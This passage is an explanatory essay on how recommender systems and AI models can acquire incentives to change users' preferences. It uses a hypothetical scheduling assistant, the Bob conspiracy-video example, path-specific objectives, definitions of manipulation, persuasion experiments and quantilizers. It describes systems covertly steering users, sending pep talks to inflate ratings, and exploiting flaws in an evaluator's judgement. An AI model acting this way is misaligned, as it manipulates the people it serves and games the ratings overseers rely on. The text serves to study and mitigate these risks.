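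$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it changes how the person develops. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's development unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

The definition deliberately includes both changes that themselves raise the score and changes that are only a side effect of pursuing a high score. Finding an incentive therefore doesn't show that the system exploits anyone.

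For many products, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random recommendations as a substitute in their simulations. Marta's developers could do better by giving a random group of users the plain calendar planner. Both groups would rate the same ten written descriptions of weeks when they join and again after three months. If the assistant's users come to rate half-finished weeks more generously than the planner's users do, the assistant has changed their standards. If the changes in individual users' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 700 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 points. The descriptions have to stay the same because a change in users' ordinary Sunday ratings could come from their weeks, their standards or both.

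### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The main example in the 2024 paper is Bob, who is not a conspiracy theorist but would become one if the system showed him conspiracy content. At each step the system either shows him such content or does nothing. Bob's scores depend on his state:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

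If the system shows the content, Bob is in the influenced state at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to the natural state.

Suppose the objective is real-time reward, which scores each step by how Bob judges it at the time. The first push scores −100 because natural Bob hates it, and each later push scores +100.

| Horizon | Always push | Never push | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
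| 1 step | −100 | 10 | Never push |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | Never push |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Always push |

Under the real-time objective, the best policy at any horizon longer than two steps turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way, even though the model of Bob contains no error. Natural Bob would score three pushes at −300, including those aimed at his later self, while influenced Bob would score them at +300. The objective uses natural Bob's opinion only at the first step.

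The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If natural Bob scored the first push at −1,000 instead of −100, pushing would still score higher from the thirteenth step, by 200 to 130. If natural Bob really objects, his objection should arguably grow with the number of steps at stake, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A defender of the objective could accept the result and say Bob is better off overall. This defence assumes that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale and that it makes sense to add them up.

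A variation on another of their examples shows why that is doubtful. Marta gives a plain week a 6 and a week full of pep talks a 5. She rates any week that follows a week of pep talks three points higher, so a plain week then gets a 9 and another week of pep talks gets an 8. Ten plain weeks add up to 60, but nine weeks of pep talks followed by a plain week add up to 78. An assistant that maximises the total will choose pep talks because they raise her later ratings, even though Marta prefers a plain week whether or not she has just had pep talks.

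Within a single week, Marta's assistant has a different objective, because on Sunday she judges the whole week by the preferences she has then. Carroll and colleagues call this final reward, and they think standard preference training for language models can resemble it, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Under this objective, influencing the user can raise the score immediately. In Bob's case, doing nothing scores +10, while pushing him once scores +100 because the influenced Bob judges the result. If Marta's assistant spends Saturday convincing her that paperwork hardly matters, it can improve her rating of everything she put off since Monday.

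### Scoring by the preferences people start with

If the assistant can influence Marta's later preferences, developers could record her preferences at the start and use those to score everything afterwards. Making her easier to please would then not raise the assistant's score. This is called the initial reward objective. Developers commonly do something similar when they learn a reward model once and then train a system against it over long simulated conversations.

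The objective protects Bob if he is in his natural state when the developers record his preferences. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the policy that scores best keeps showing him conspiracy content and pushes him back if he happens to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Surveying Bob again may not help, because he will keep saying he wants more conspiracy content. They also give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

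Scoring by initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave those preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life, no longer want to be a poet, and score each step at −10. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he is.

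Parfit's example shows that a system can change preferences as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Nothing rewards the change in Derek, but his ambition leads to a life that changes him. Similarly, Marta might say in January that she wants to work every evening until she gets a promotion. An assistant that holds her to this could leave her exhausted and wanting something else by May, while still scoring well on the preferences she stated in January.

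### Why a shorter horizon is not a safe default

Pushing Bob only benefits the system from the third step, so developers might prevent influence by having the system look just one or two steps ahead. This works against some kinds of influence, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if training only counts the next five. Even when a strategy fits within a short horizon, the system may have too little time left to make up for the reward it lost at the start.

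The theorem in the 2024 paper covers cases with a finite number of situations, two cognitive states and no randomness, in which a particular action permanently moves the person from the first state to the second. If the long-run average of real-time reward is higher after the change than the best average the system could achieve without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

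The proof relies on the fact that the system pays the cost of changing someone once but receives the benefit at every later step. If the change takes $k$ steps, costs $C$ points in total compared with leaving the person alone, and then adds $\delta$ points per step, it pays when

$$H > k + \frac{C}{\delta}.$$

Suppose that the assistant needs four weeks to lower Marta's expectations, that her ratings fall by a total of 2 points in that time, and that they are 0.1 points higher than before in every week afterwards. The gains make up for the loss after 24 weeks, so the assistant has a reason to lower her expectations if it maximises ratings over a year, but not over a month. An effect as small as 0.1 points would be hard to notice in any one user.

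Some ways of influencing users raise a system's score only over short horizons. In the clickbait example, misleading videos get more engagement at first but make users lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives an ordinary video a 5 and clickbait an 8, but gives every video after any clickbait a 2. Clickbait then scores higher over one step (8 against 5) but lower over three (12 against 15). According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons, and its tests succeeded. They warn that a horizon long enough to expose the harm from clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn how to make viewing addictive.

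Testing only a few horizons can miss an incentive to influence preferences. In an example constructed by Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen. A developer who tested only five and twenty steps would find no incentive.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner can give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only the current step should never do this, and with ordinary training, learners almost never did. With population-based training and large populations, they often did. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but selecting the learners with the best results favoured those that gained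 later rewards.

Even without selection, a Q-learning system with no weight on future rewards made the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous action, so a sacrifice often coincided with the reward from the previous one, and the system credited that reward to the current sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues greatly reduced the behaviour in both cases by moving learners between copies of the game, so that others collected the benefit of their sacrifices, but this didn't work well in the news simulation.

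The choice of measure can also lengthen the system's planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks each video separately but predicts the total watch time of the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. They show that such a system converges on the same policy as one that plans the whole session if developers repeatedly deploy it and retrain it on the results, and if its predictions become accurate enough. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly.

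Marta's assistant picks one suggestion at a time, but it uses a forecast of Sunday's rating, so its horizon is at least the rest of the week. If the developers also test several versions and keep the one with the best ratings after three months, their selection works like population-based training, and the effective horizon may be closer to three months. To estimate the effective horizon, they should find the longest period covered by any measure they use for training, retraining or choosing between versions.

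### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble ones researchers have used or proposed. They assume developers know every cognitive state the person could reach and how each action would change it, so none of the failures comes from a lack of information.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Pays for making someone easier to please, as with Bob |
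| Final reward | The person's at the end | Pays for influence even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, or changes the person anyway, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Gives no credit for improving on natural development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter their natural development | Often allows nothing except inaction |
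| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait and gives up useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Requires a judgement about which set is correct, and can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Often allows nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, needs more explanation. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy as cognitive state $\theta$ would score it, the policy must satisfy

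$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

A policy passes only if no version of the person thinks the system made things worse than doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Neither step requires comparing one version's scores with another's, so if Marta has become a generous rater, her higher scores get no extra weight.

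The rule allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. It must not influence Bob, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy content. It must not influence Derek either, because the unhappy poet he could become would object.

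Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in a real product. A myopic objective may be good enough for choosing between dentist appointments. The conclusion is strongest for a general assistant, because a single objective has to cover many kinds of influence. Even there, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing preferences.

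### When changing the person is the purpose

A teacher has failed if students' interests and beliefs are the same as they would have been without any lessons. People often go to therapy because they want to react differently to their own lives. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. *Constructive Alignment* goes further, arguing that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should aim to govern it responsibly.

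This is a serious objection to treating every preference shift as damage. The calendar planner would influence Marta too, if only by showing her how many evenings she spends on paperwork. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. In the first case, a good argument or new evidence can still change Marta's mind, but in the second, the system would have a reason to shield her from both.

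But neither the objection nor the scores alone are enough for developers to decide which influence to allow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy videos, but any rule that uses only the scores and the transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

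The scores leave out the information that separates Bob from Diana, such as whether the content is true and whether the person asked for the change. Carroll and colleagues note that the framework can't directly represent a person's preferences about their own preferences, but an assistant can ask about them. Diana may have hired the trainer because she knows that she will refuse when she is tired. She might have good reasons to refuse on a particular evening, but her request still gives the trainer a better basis for nudging her than a forecast that she will be grateful afterwards.

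A person's gratitude afterwards is weak evidence that the influence was good for them, because successful manipulation produces gratitude too. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has suggested a stricter test for nudges, in which the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to a series of actions and to every state the person could reach.

Marta's developers could apply the before-and-after test to each kind of change they expect. If the assistant teaches her a quicker way to sort receipts, she would probably welcome it in January and still be glad of it in April, even if she comes to mind paperwork less. If it gets her used to half-finished weeks without telling her, she may be content in April, but she would have objected in January. She might at first resist becoming less hard on herself and later value it, so the test would rule that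 change out, perhaps wrongly. The developers could instead describe the change to her in January and let her decide whether the assistant should work towards it.

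## Telling understanding a person apart from steering them

Marta can agree in January to a change that the developers describe to her, but they can't describe everything the assistant will do in a year. Suppose it learns that she works badly after nine in the evening, and it starts putting her paperwork in the morning. It also learns that a warm message late on Sunday raises her rating, and it starts sending one. Both habits depend on knowing her well, but only the change to her paperwork raises her rating by making her week better.

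Most cases are less clear, so it helps to compare the assistant with a maths teacher who earns a bonus when students do well in an exam, and an advertiser who sells paper diaries by targeting people who have just missed a deadline. Both know a lot about people and earn money by changing them.

### Tracing the route to the score

In a simple causal influence diagram of Marta's assistant, arrows show what affects what, and two routes lead from a suggestion to the rating:

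$$\text{suggestion} \to \text{week} \to \text{rating}, \qquad \text{suggestion} \to \text{standards} \to \text{rating}.$$

Another arrow, which represents understanding, runs from Marta's current standards to the suggestion, because the assistant uses what it knows about those standards to choose what to suggest. Steering requires a path from the suggestion, through her standards, to the score. Without that path, the assistant would gain nothing by changing her standards, however well it knew them.

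Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system to ignore the second route. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it could easily do damage. A person's political beliefs are one example. Developers can't solve the problem by rewarding the right beliefs, because there may be no ranking they could defend.

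A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. For a single step, with suggestion $a$, default $\bar a$, week $S$, standards $Z$ and rating $R$, the score is

$$U(a) = R(S_a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The week is the one that follows from the suggestion, but the standards are the ones Marta would have had under the default. With invented numbers, the two objectives favour different suggestions:

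| Suggestion | Week by her usual standards | Effect on her standards | Rating she gives | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort receipts tonight, rest tomorrow | 7 | None | 7 | 7 |
| Postpone the receipts, with a pep talk | 6 | 2 points more generous | 8 | 6 |

An assistant that maximises the rating sends the pep talk. With the path-specific objective, it suggests the receipts.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were standing on the path whatever it does. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short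 way, so it reacts to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them.

A system can still change users' interests after its reason to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But they add that this could fail if the content a person finds most interesting happens to be content that would radicalise them.

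The developers would also have to estimate how Marta would have rated the pep-talk week without the pep talk, which they can never observe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify such effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or extra assumptions. The choice of default matters too. Holding her standards at their January level is roughly the initial reward objective, and letting them develop as they would have without the assistant is roughly the natural shifts objective. Under either objective, the assistant could still lead Derek to become an unhappy poet.

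The teacher and the advertiser show how much depends on which parts count as delicate. The teacher's bonus depends on a route through the students' knowledge, which nobody wants to cut. If the school also paid for good student ratings, a second route would run through how much the students like the teacher, who could then raise the bonus by marking generously. The advertiser's sales depend on what Marta wants and what she knows about diaries. If everything in her mind counted as delicate, the advertiser would get no credit even for a truthful price list. People still have to decide which influence is acceptable, because the diagram only shows where influence occurs.

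### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the competing definitions and finds that they draw on four features.

The first is an incentive to influence the person, like the one in Bob's case. Intent is present if the system reliably acts on that incentive in a way that makes sense as planning towards its objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. On one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off on balance without it.

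| Feature | Assistant that sends pep talks before the rating | Maths teacher with an exam bonus | Diary advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, generous standards raise the score | Yes, knowledge raises results | Yes, wanting a diary raises sales |
| Intent | Unknown without a test | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | High, since Marta sees the message but not its purpose | Low | Partial, since she recognises an advertisement but may not know why she is seeing it now |
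| Harm | A fine, if she files late | Usually none | Depends on whether she uses the diary |

The teacher and the advertiser differ mainly in covertness and harm, not in incentive or intent, and covertness and harm are the hardest of the four to measure. If developers ask Marta whether she knows what the assistant is doing, she may be wrong, and the question itself may lead her to say yes. To measure harm, developers have to judge how she would have fared otherwise and whether that would have been better.

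One way to test for intent, described by Carroll and colleagues, is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Marta's developers could retrain a copy of the assistant on ratings corrected for how generous each user has become. If the pep talks disappear, the original was sending them because they made users more generous. If they remain, they may have another cause, such as imitation. Language models learn from novels and web pages that contain plenty of manipulation, and they can reproduce it even when nothing in their objective rewards it.

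Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. That leaves out many ordinary cases of manipulation that the target can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, which works best if she doesn't notice. But he could also nag her continually or threaten to sulk, and she would know exactly what he was doing. An assistant that reminded Marta six times an evening to rate her week would also be pressuring her openly.

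*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, from influence that counters reason, by triggering emotions or desires that the person notices but that go against their considered judgement. An adviser can combine these kinds of influence with honest argument, as when a fitness coach gives sound reasons to exercise and also shames a client about their body. Developers should therefore judge individual messages, since an overall verdict on the assistant would average the honest arguments with the other kinds of influence.

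Developers should also count attempts at manipulation separately from results, because a model that tries to frighten a user and fails has still done something they should fix. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They measured how often a model used manipulative cues, and separately how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a group that only read information cards.

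Legal definitions can be narrower. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes the draft ban that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 for the EU's AI Act. The ban applied only where a technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not have covered a pep talk that costs Marta a small fine.

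### Reasons she can assess and methods she would accept

An influential philosophical account, summarised in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is unwarranted. For example, Irving tricks Tonya if he makes her feel guilty when he knows she has no reason to. The account fits a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails, but it fits Marta's assistant badly because, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains, people generally think AI systems have no intentions, and the developers may not have meant to trick anyone.

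The developers can avoid the problem by examining whether the assistant gives Marta reasons she can check. "Filing tonight avoids the fine" is such a reason, but a countdown clock beside the rating form gives her none. The teacher does well on this test because a proof contains everything a student needs to reject it. The advertiser's price and page count also pass, but a photograph of a serene woman at a tidy desk does not.

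True reasons can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane and tells the friend about real recent crashes. To detect this selective use of facts, the developers could keep the facts about Marta's tax return fixed and reverse which plan has the higher predicted rating. If the assistant then argues for the other plan, it is choosing its arguments for their effect on the rating.

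The other ethical test, which concerns the method, is whether Marta would accept the influence if she knew how it worked and why the assistant was using it. The classic source for this idea is Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, published in 1785, which requires us to treat people never merely as means, but always also as ends. Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. The lender can't agree to this plan, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

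Kant's formula forbids using people merely as a means, so it doesn't forbid earning money from them. The diary advertiser uses Marta as a means to a sale, which is fine if she could know the whole sales strategy and still want the diary. She might object to the advertiser's timing. By contrast, an exercise usually still works when students know exactly why their teacher set it. For software, the principle applies most naturally to the developers. If they choose an objective in which Marta's judgement matters only as a number to raise, they are using it as a tool, whatever happens inside the assistant.

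The evidence suggests that telling people about an influence often makes little difference to whether it works, so checking whether it survives disclosure is a poor substitute for this test. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labelling a message as written by AI or by a human expert didn't change how persuasive it was, even though most participants believed the label. These labels disclosed only the author, which is much less than explaining the method. Still, if Marta's rating rises after a pep talk that she knows is meant to raise it, this doesn't show that she approves, so the developers have to ask her.

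### Searching for what an evaluator will like

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a more radical argument against optimising for people's reactions. Turner objected to any design in which an agent's goal is to find the plans an evaluator would rate most highly. The evaluator could be a reward model, a person, or even a prediction of what Albert Einstein would think of the plan after long reflection.

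Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, or she can make him care about plans she would judge to be hard work. At first the two versions of the child behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that involves him. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit this or any other flaw in her judgement. The child who cares about her judgement starts spending time near the gym teacher. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds larger flaws and eventually an argument so persuasive that she would give any rating he likes.

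The selection errors among the fifty suggestions arose by chance, but Turner's agent deliberately looks for plans that the evaluator overrates, because they look best to it. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary plans therefore gives little protection. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

The argument doesn't cover every use of ratings. A person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't trying to maximise the feeling that a plan sounds fun. Turner also didn't object here to using ratings in training, since an agent that has received rewards doesn't necessarily end up wanting them. Turner expected the problem to be mild when the set of possible actions is small.

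Rohin Shah replied that the alternative has a matching weakness. In trying to instil the value of hard work, the mother might produce a child who loves difficulty, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse grades. A developer who rewards an AI for making diamonds might accidentally reward pictures of diamonds. In both designs, a capable system pursues something slightly wrong. Shah added that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes. An evaluator can also express uncertainty, for instance by favouring plans that give people time to decide what they want, whereas a built-in value has to be roughly right from the start.

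Turner answered that an agent's values don't have to be as exact as an evaluator does. Nobody loves their mother in exactly the correct way, and small differences do no harm. An agent that cares about diamonds will also try not to fool itself about them, whereas an agent that cares about ratings has an incentive to fool the rater. Shah didn't think this settled the matter, because an agent with the wrong value would guard it just as carefully.

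Neither Turner nor Shah had experiments to settle how training shapes a system's motivations. But even after Shah's reply, Turner's argument supports a practical distinction between scheduling and writing messages for a product like Marta's assistant. If the assistant can only put known tasks into free hours, few possible plans could get a mistakenly high rating from the model. If it can also write any message it likes to accompany the plan, it has an enormous number of options, many of which would affect Marta's mood or beliefs. The developers could use the predicted rating to choose the time slots but not the wording.

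### Every helper aims at effects on people

The strongest objection to all these tests is that they classify help as manipulation. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller wants the patient to feel better, and a friend who tells a joke wants a laugh. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore reject proposals to count all intentional influence as manipulation.

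Producing a reaction in someone isn't wrong in itself. If Marta asks for a joke or some encouragement, making her laugh or lifting her spirits serves a goal she chose. But she never asked the model to change her so that she gives higher ratings.

To tell understanding from steering, it helps to ask whether an action would still be worthwhile if nobody measured the result. If the exam board cancels the exam, a good teacher still has a reason to explain fractions, because the students will need them, but no reason to drill a trick that works only on that exam's multiple-choice questions. The doctor still has a reason to relieve pain if the patient never fills in a satisfaction survey. If Marta's assistant didn't collect a rating this Sunday, moving her paperwork to the morning would still be worthwhile, but the warm message timed for the rating would lose its purpose. Similarly, an advertiser's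 information that helps Marta choose a diary is useful to her even if she buys another brand, while an appeal to her guilt about the missed deadline is useful only if it produces a sale.

This thought experiment has two limits. The same message can reflect an understanding of the person and also steer them, and an assistant trained only on ratings has no other goal that would remain if the ratings stopped. Its developers have to supply another goal, such as finishing tasks on time, and check which suggestions still look worthwhile by that measure.

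### Persuasion training and personal information

Researchers can use experiments on political persuasion to compare the effect of knowing a person with the effect of optimising for a reaction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

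To optimise for persuasion, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn the system drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Marta's assistant does the same with its fifty suggestions, except that it predicts a rating. To test personal information, the researchers gave some systems the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. The accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the baselines, which make the additions easier to compare:

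| What the researchers added | Average shift without it (points) | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for predicted belief change, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Selection for predicted belief change, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personal information, all methods together | 8.5 | 0.43 |

In the open models, selection increased persuasiveness about five times as much as personal information did. In the commercial models the two effects were close. The researchers suggest that selection achieved less there because the models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. The general claim that training matters more than personalisation therefore rests partly on other comparisons, such as one between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, presumably because OpenAI had trained it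 differently, though outsiders don't know how.

The reward model is itself a human model, trained on tens of thousands of conversations, so the experiment doesn't compare optimisation with general knowledge of people. The results show that a system can become more persuasive by using general knowledge of people as a target, while a few facts about the individual add little. Those facts were less detailed than a year of Marta's ratings, and the conversations were short, so the study can't show that detailed personal knowledge is harmless.

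Selection also made the open models less accurate. The share of their claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded false claims. The most persuasive approach was packing a conversation with facts. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to do this, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, because telling one model to invent facts made it less truthful but no more persuasive.

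This is a problem for the test of whether people receive reasons they can assess. Someone could in principle check any one of those 25 claims, but nobody can check them all in nine minutes. Marta's developers should therefore limit how many reasons the assistant gives, as well as checking that they are true.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though some models were clearly more persuasive than others.

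### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

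Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a calculation they chose after seeing the data, the researchers also treated one survey question as an imaginary referendum. The shift was 1 percentage point for the covert group, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and 21 points for the open conversation.

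The covert assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added suggested questions and economic news to the platform. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who heard the assistant's arguments because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

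Timing also accounts for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. For people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the arguments was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That analysis was also unplanned, and these people may differ from the rest.

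The comparison helps distinguish how covert an influence is from how effective it is. People in the open conversation rated the chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. Users of the covert assistant noticed some bias and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Developers who judge influence only by whether it is hidden would miss open persuasion, which was the stronger kind here.

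The study provides little evidence about optimisation, because the covert assistant followed a restrained written instruction and wasn't trained to find out what changes minds. In a side test, though, Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from users and generated replies under both the covert and the open instructions. A publicly available reward model, used as a stand-in for people's preferences, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training against such a model would therefore favour covert persuasion over open persuasion. The researchers didn't report scores for neutral replies, so the test doesn't show whether training would favour persuasion over neutrality.

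Marta's assistant differs from the covert one in two ways that make the small effect less reassuring. It chooses suggestions for the reaction it predicts, and it has a chance to steer her in every conversation, because every conversation is about her week. The developers could test whether its knowledge of her or its way of choosing suggestions does more to change her standards by varying both. Some assistants would have their user's full history and others only the calendar. Within each group, half would choose suggestions by predicted rating and half by deadlines. If users' standards shift only when the assistant chooses by predicted rating, the developers can keep the history and change the objective.

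## Choosing an objective and limiting how hard it is pursued

The developers of Marta's assistant can keep the predicted rating as the objective and search less hard for high scores, or they can choose an objective that rewards the assistant less for changing her preferences. Limiting the search is usually easier, but it mainly reduces harm from errors in the rating model and does much less to limit preference shifts.

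### Sampling from the top of what people ordinarily do

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a set of good actions instead of taking the one with the highest score. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by predicted utility and samples from the top fraction $q$.

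The limit on harm follows from one fact. Discarding all but the top fraction $q$ makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c(a) \geq 0$ is the harm from action $a$, including harm that nobody thought to measure, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

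With $q = 0.01$, expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. Suppose human planners have written 1,000 suggestions for users like Marta, and one of them is dangerous but gets the highest predicted rating. A planner who picked at random would send it 0.1% of the time, and an assistant that maximises the rating would always send it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the top ten, so it sends the dangerous suggestion 10% of the time. With $q = 0.1$, the figure is 1%.

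Best-of-$n$ has a similar limit, since choosing the best of 50 candidates makes no suggestion more than 50 times as likely as it would be in a single draw. But the best of 50 averages the 98th percentile of predicted ratings, whereas a random pick from the top 2% averages the 99th, with the same limit on harm. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. In practice, the assistant could draft 500 suggestions and send one of the top ten at random.

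A factor of 100 is reassuring only if ordinary harm is very rare. If 3% of ordinary suggestions come with a manipulative pep talk, every suggestion sent by a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could include one. The limit also assumes that the base distribution stays fixed. If the developers train the drafting model on predicted ratings, its "ordinary" drafts get worse, and the factor of 100 multiplies a higher level of harm.

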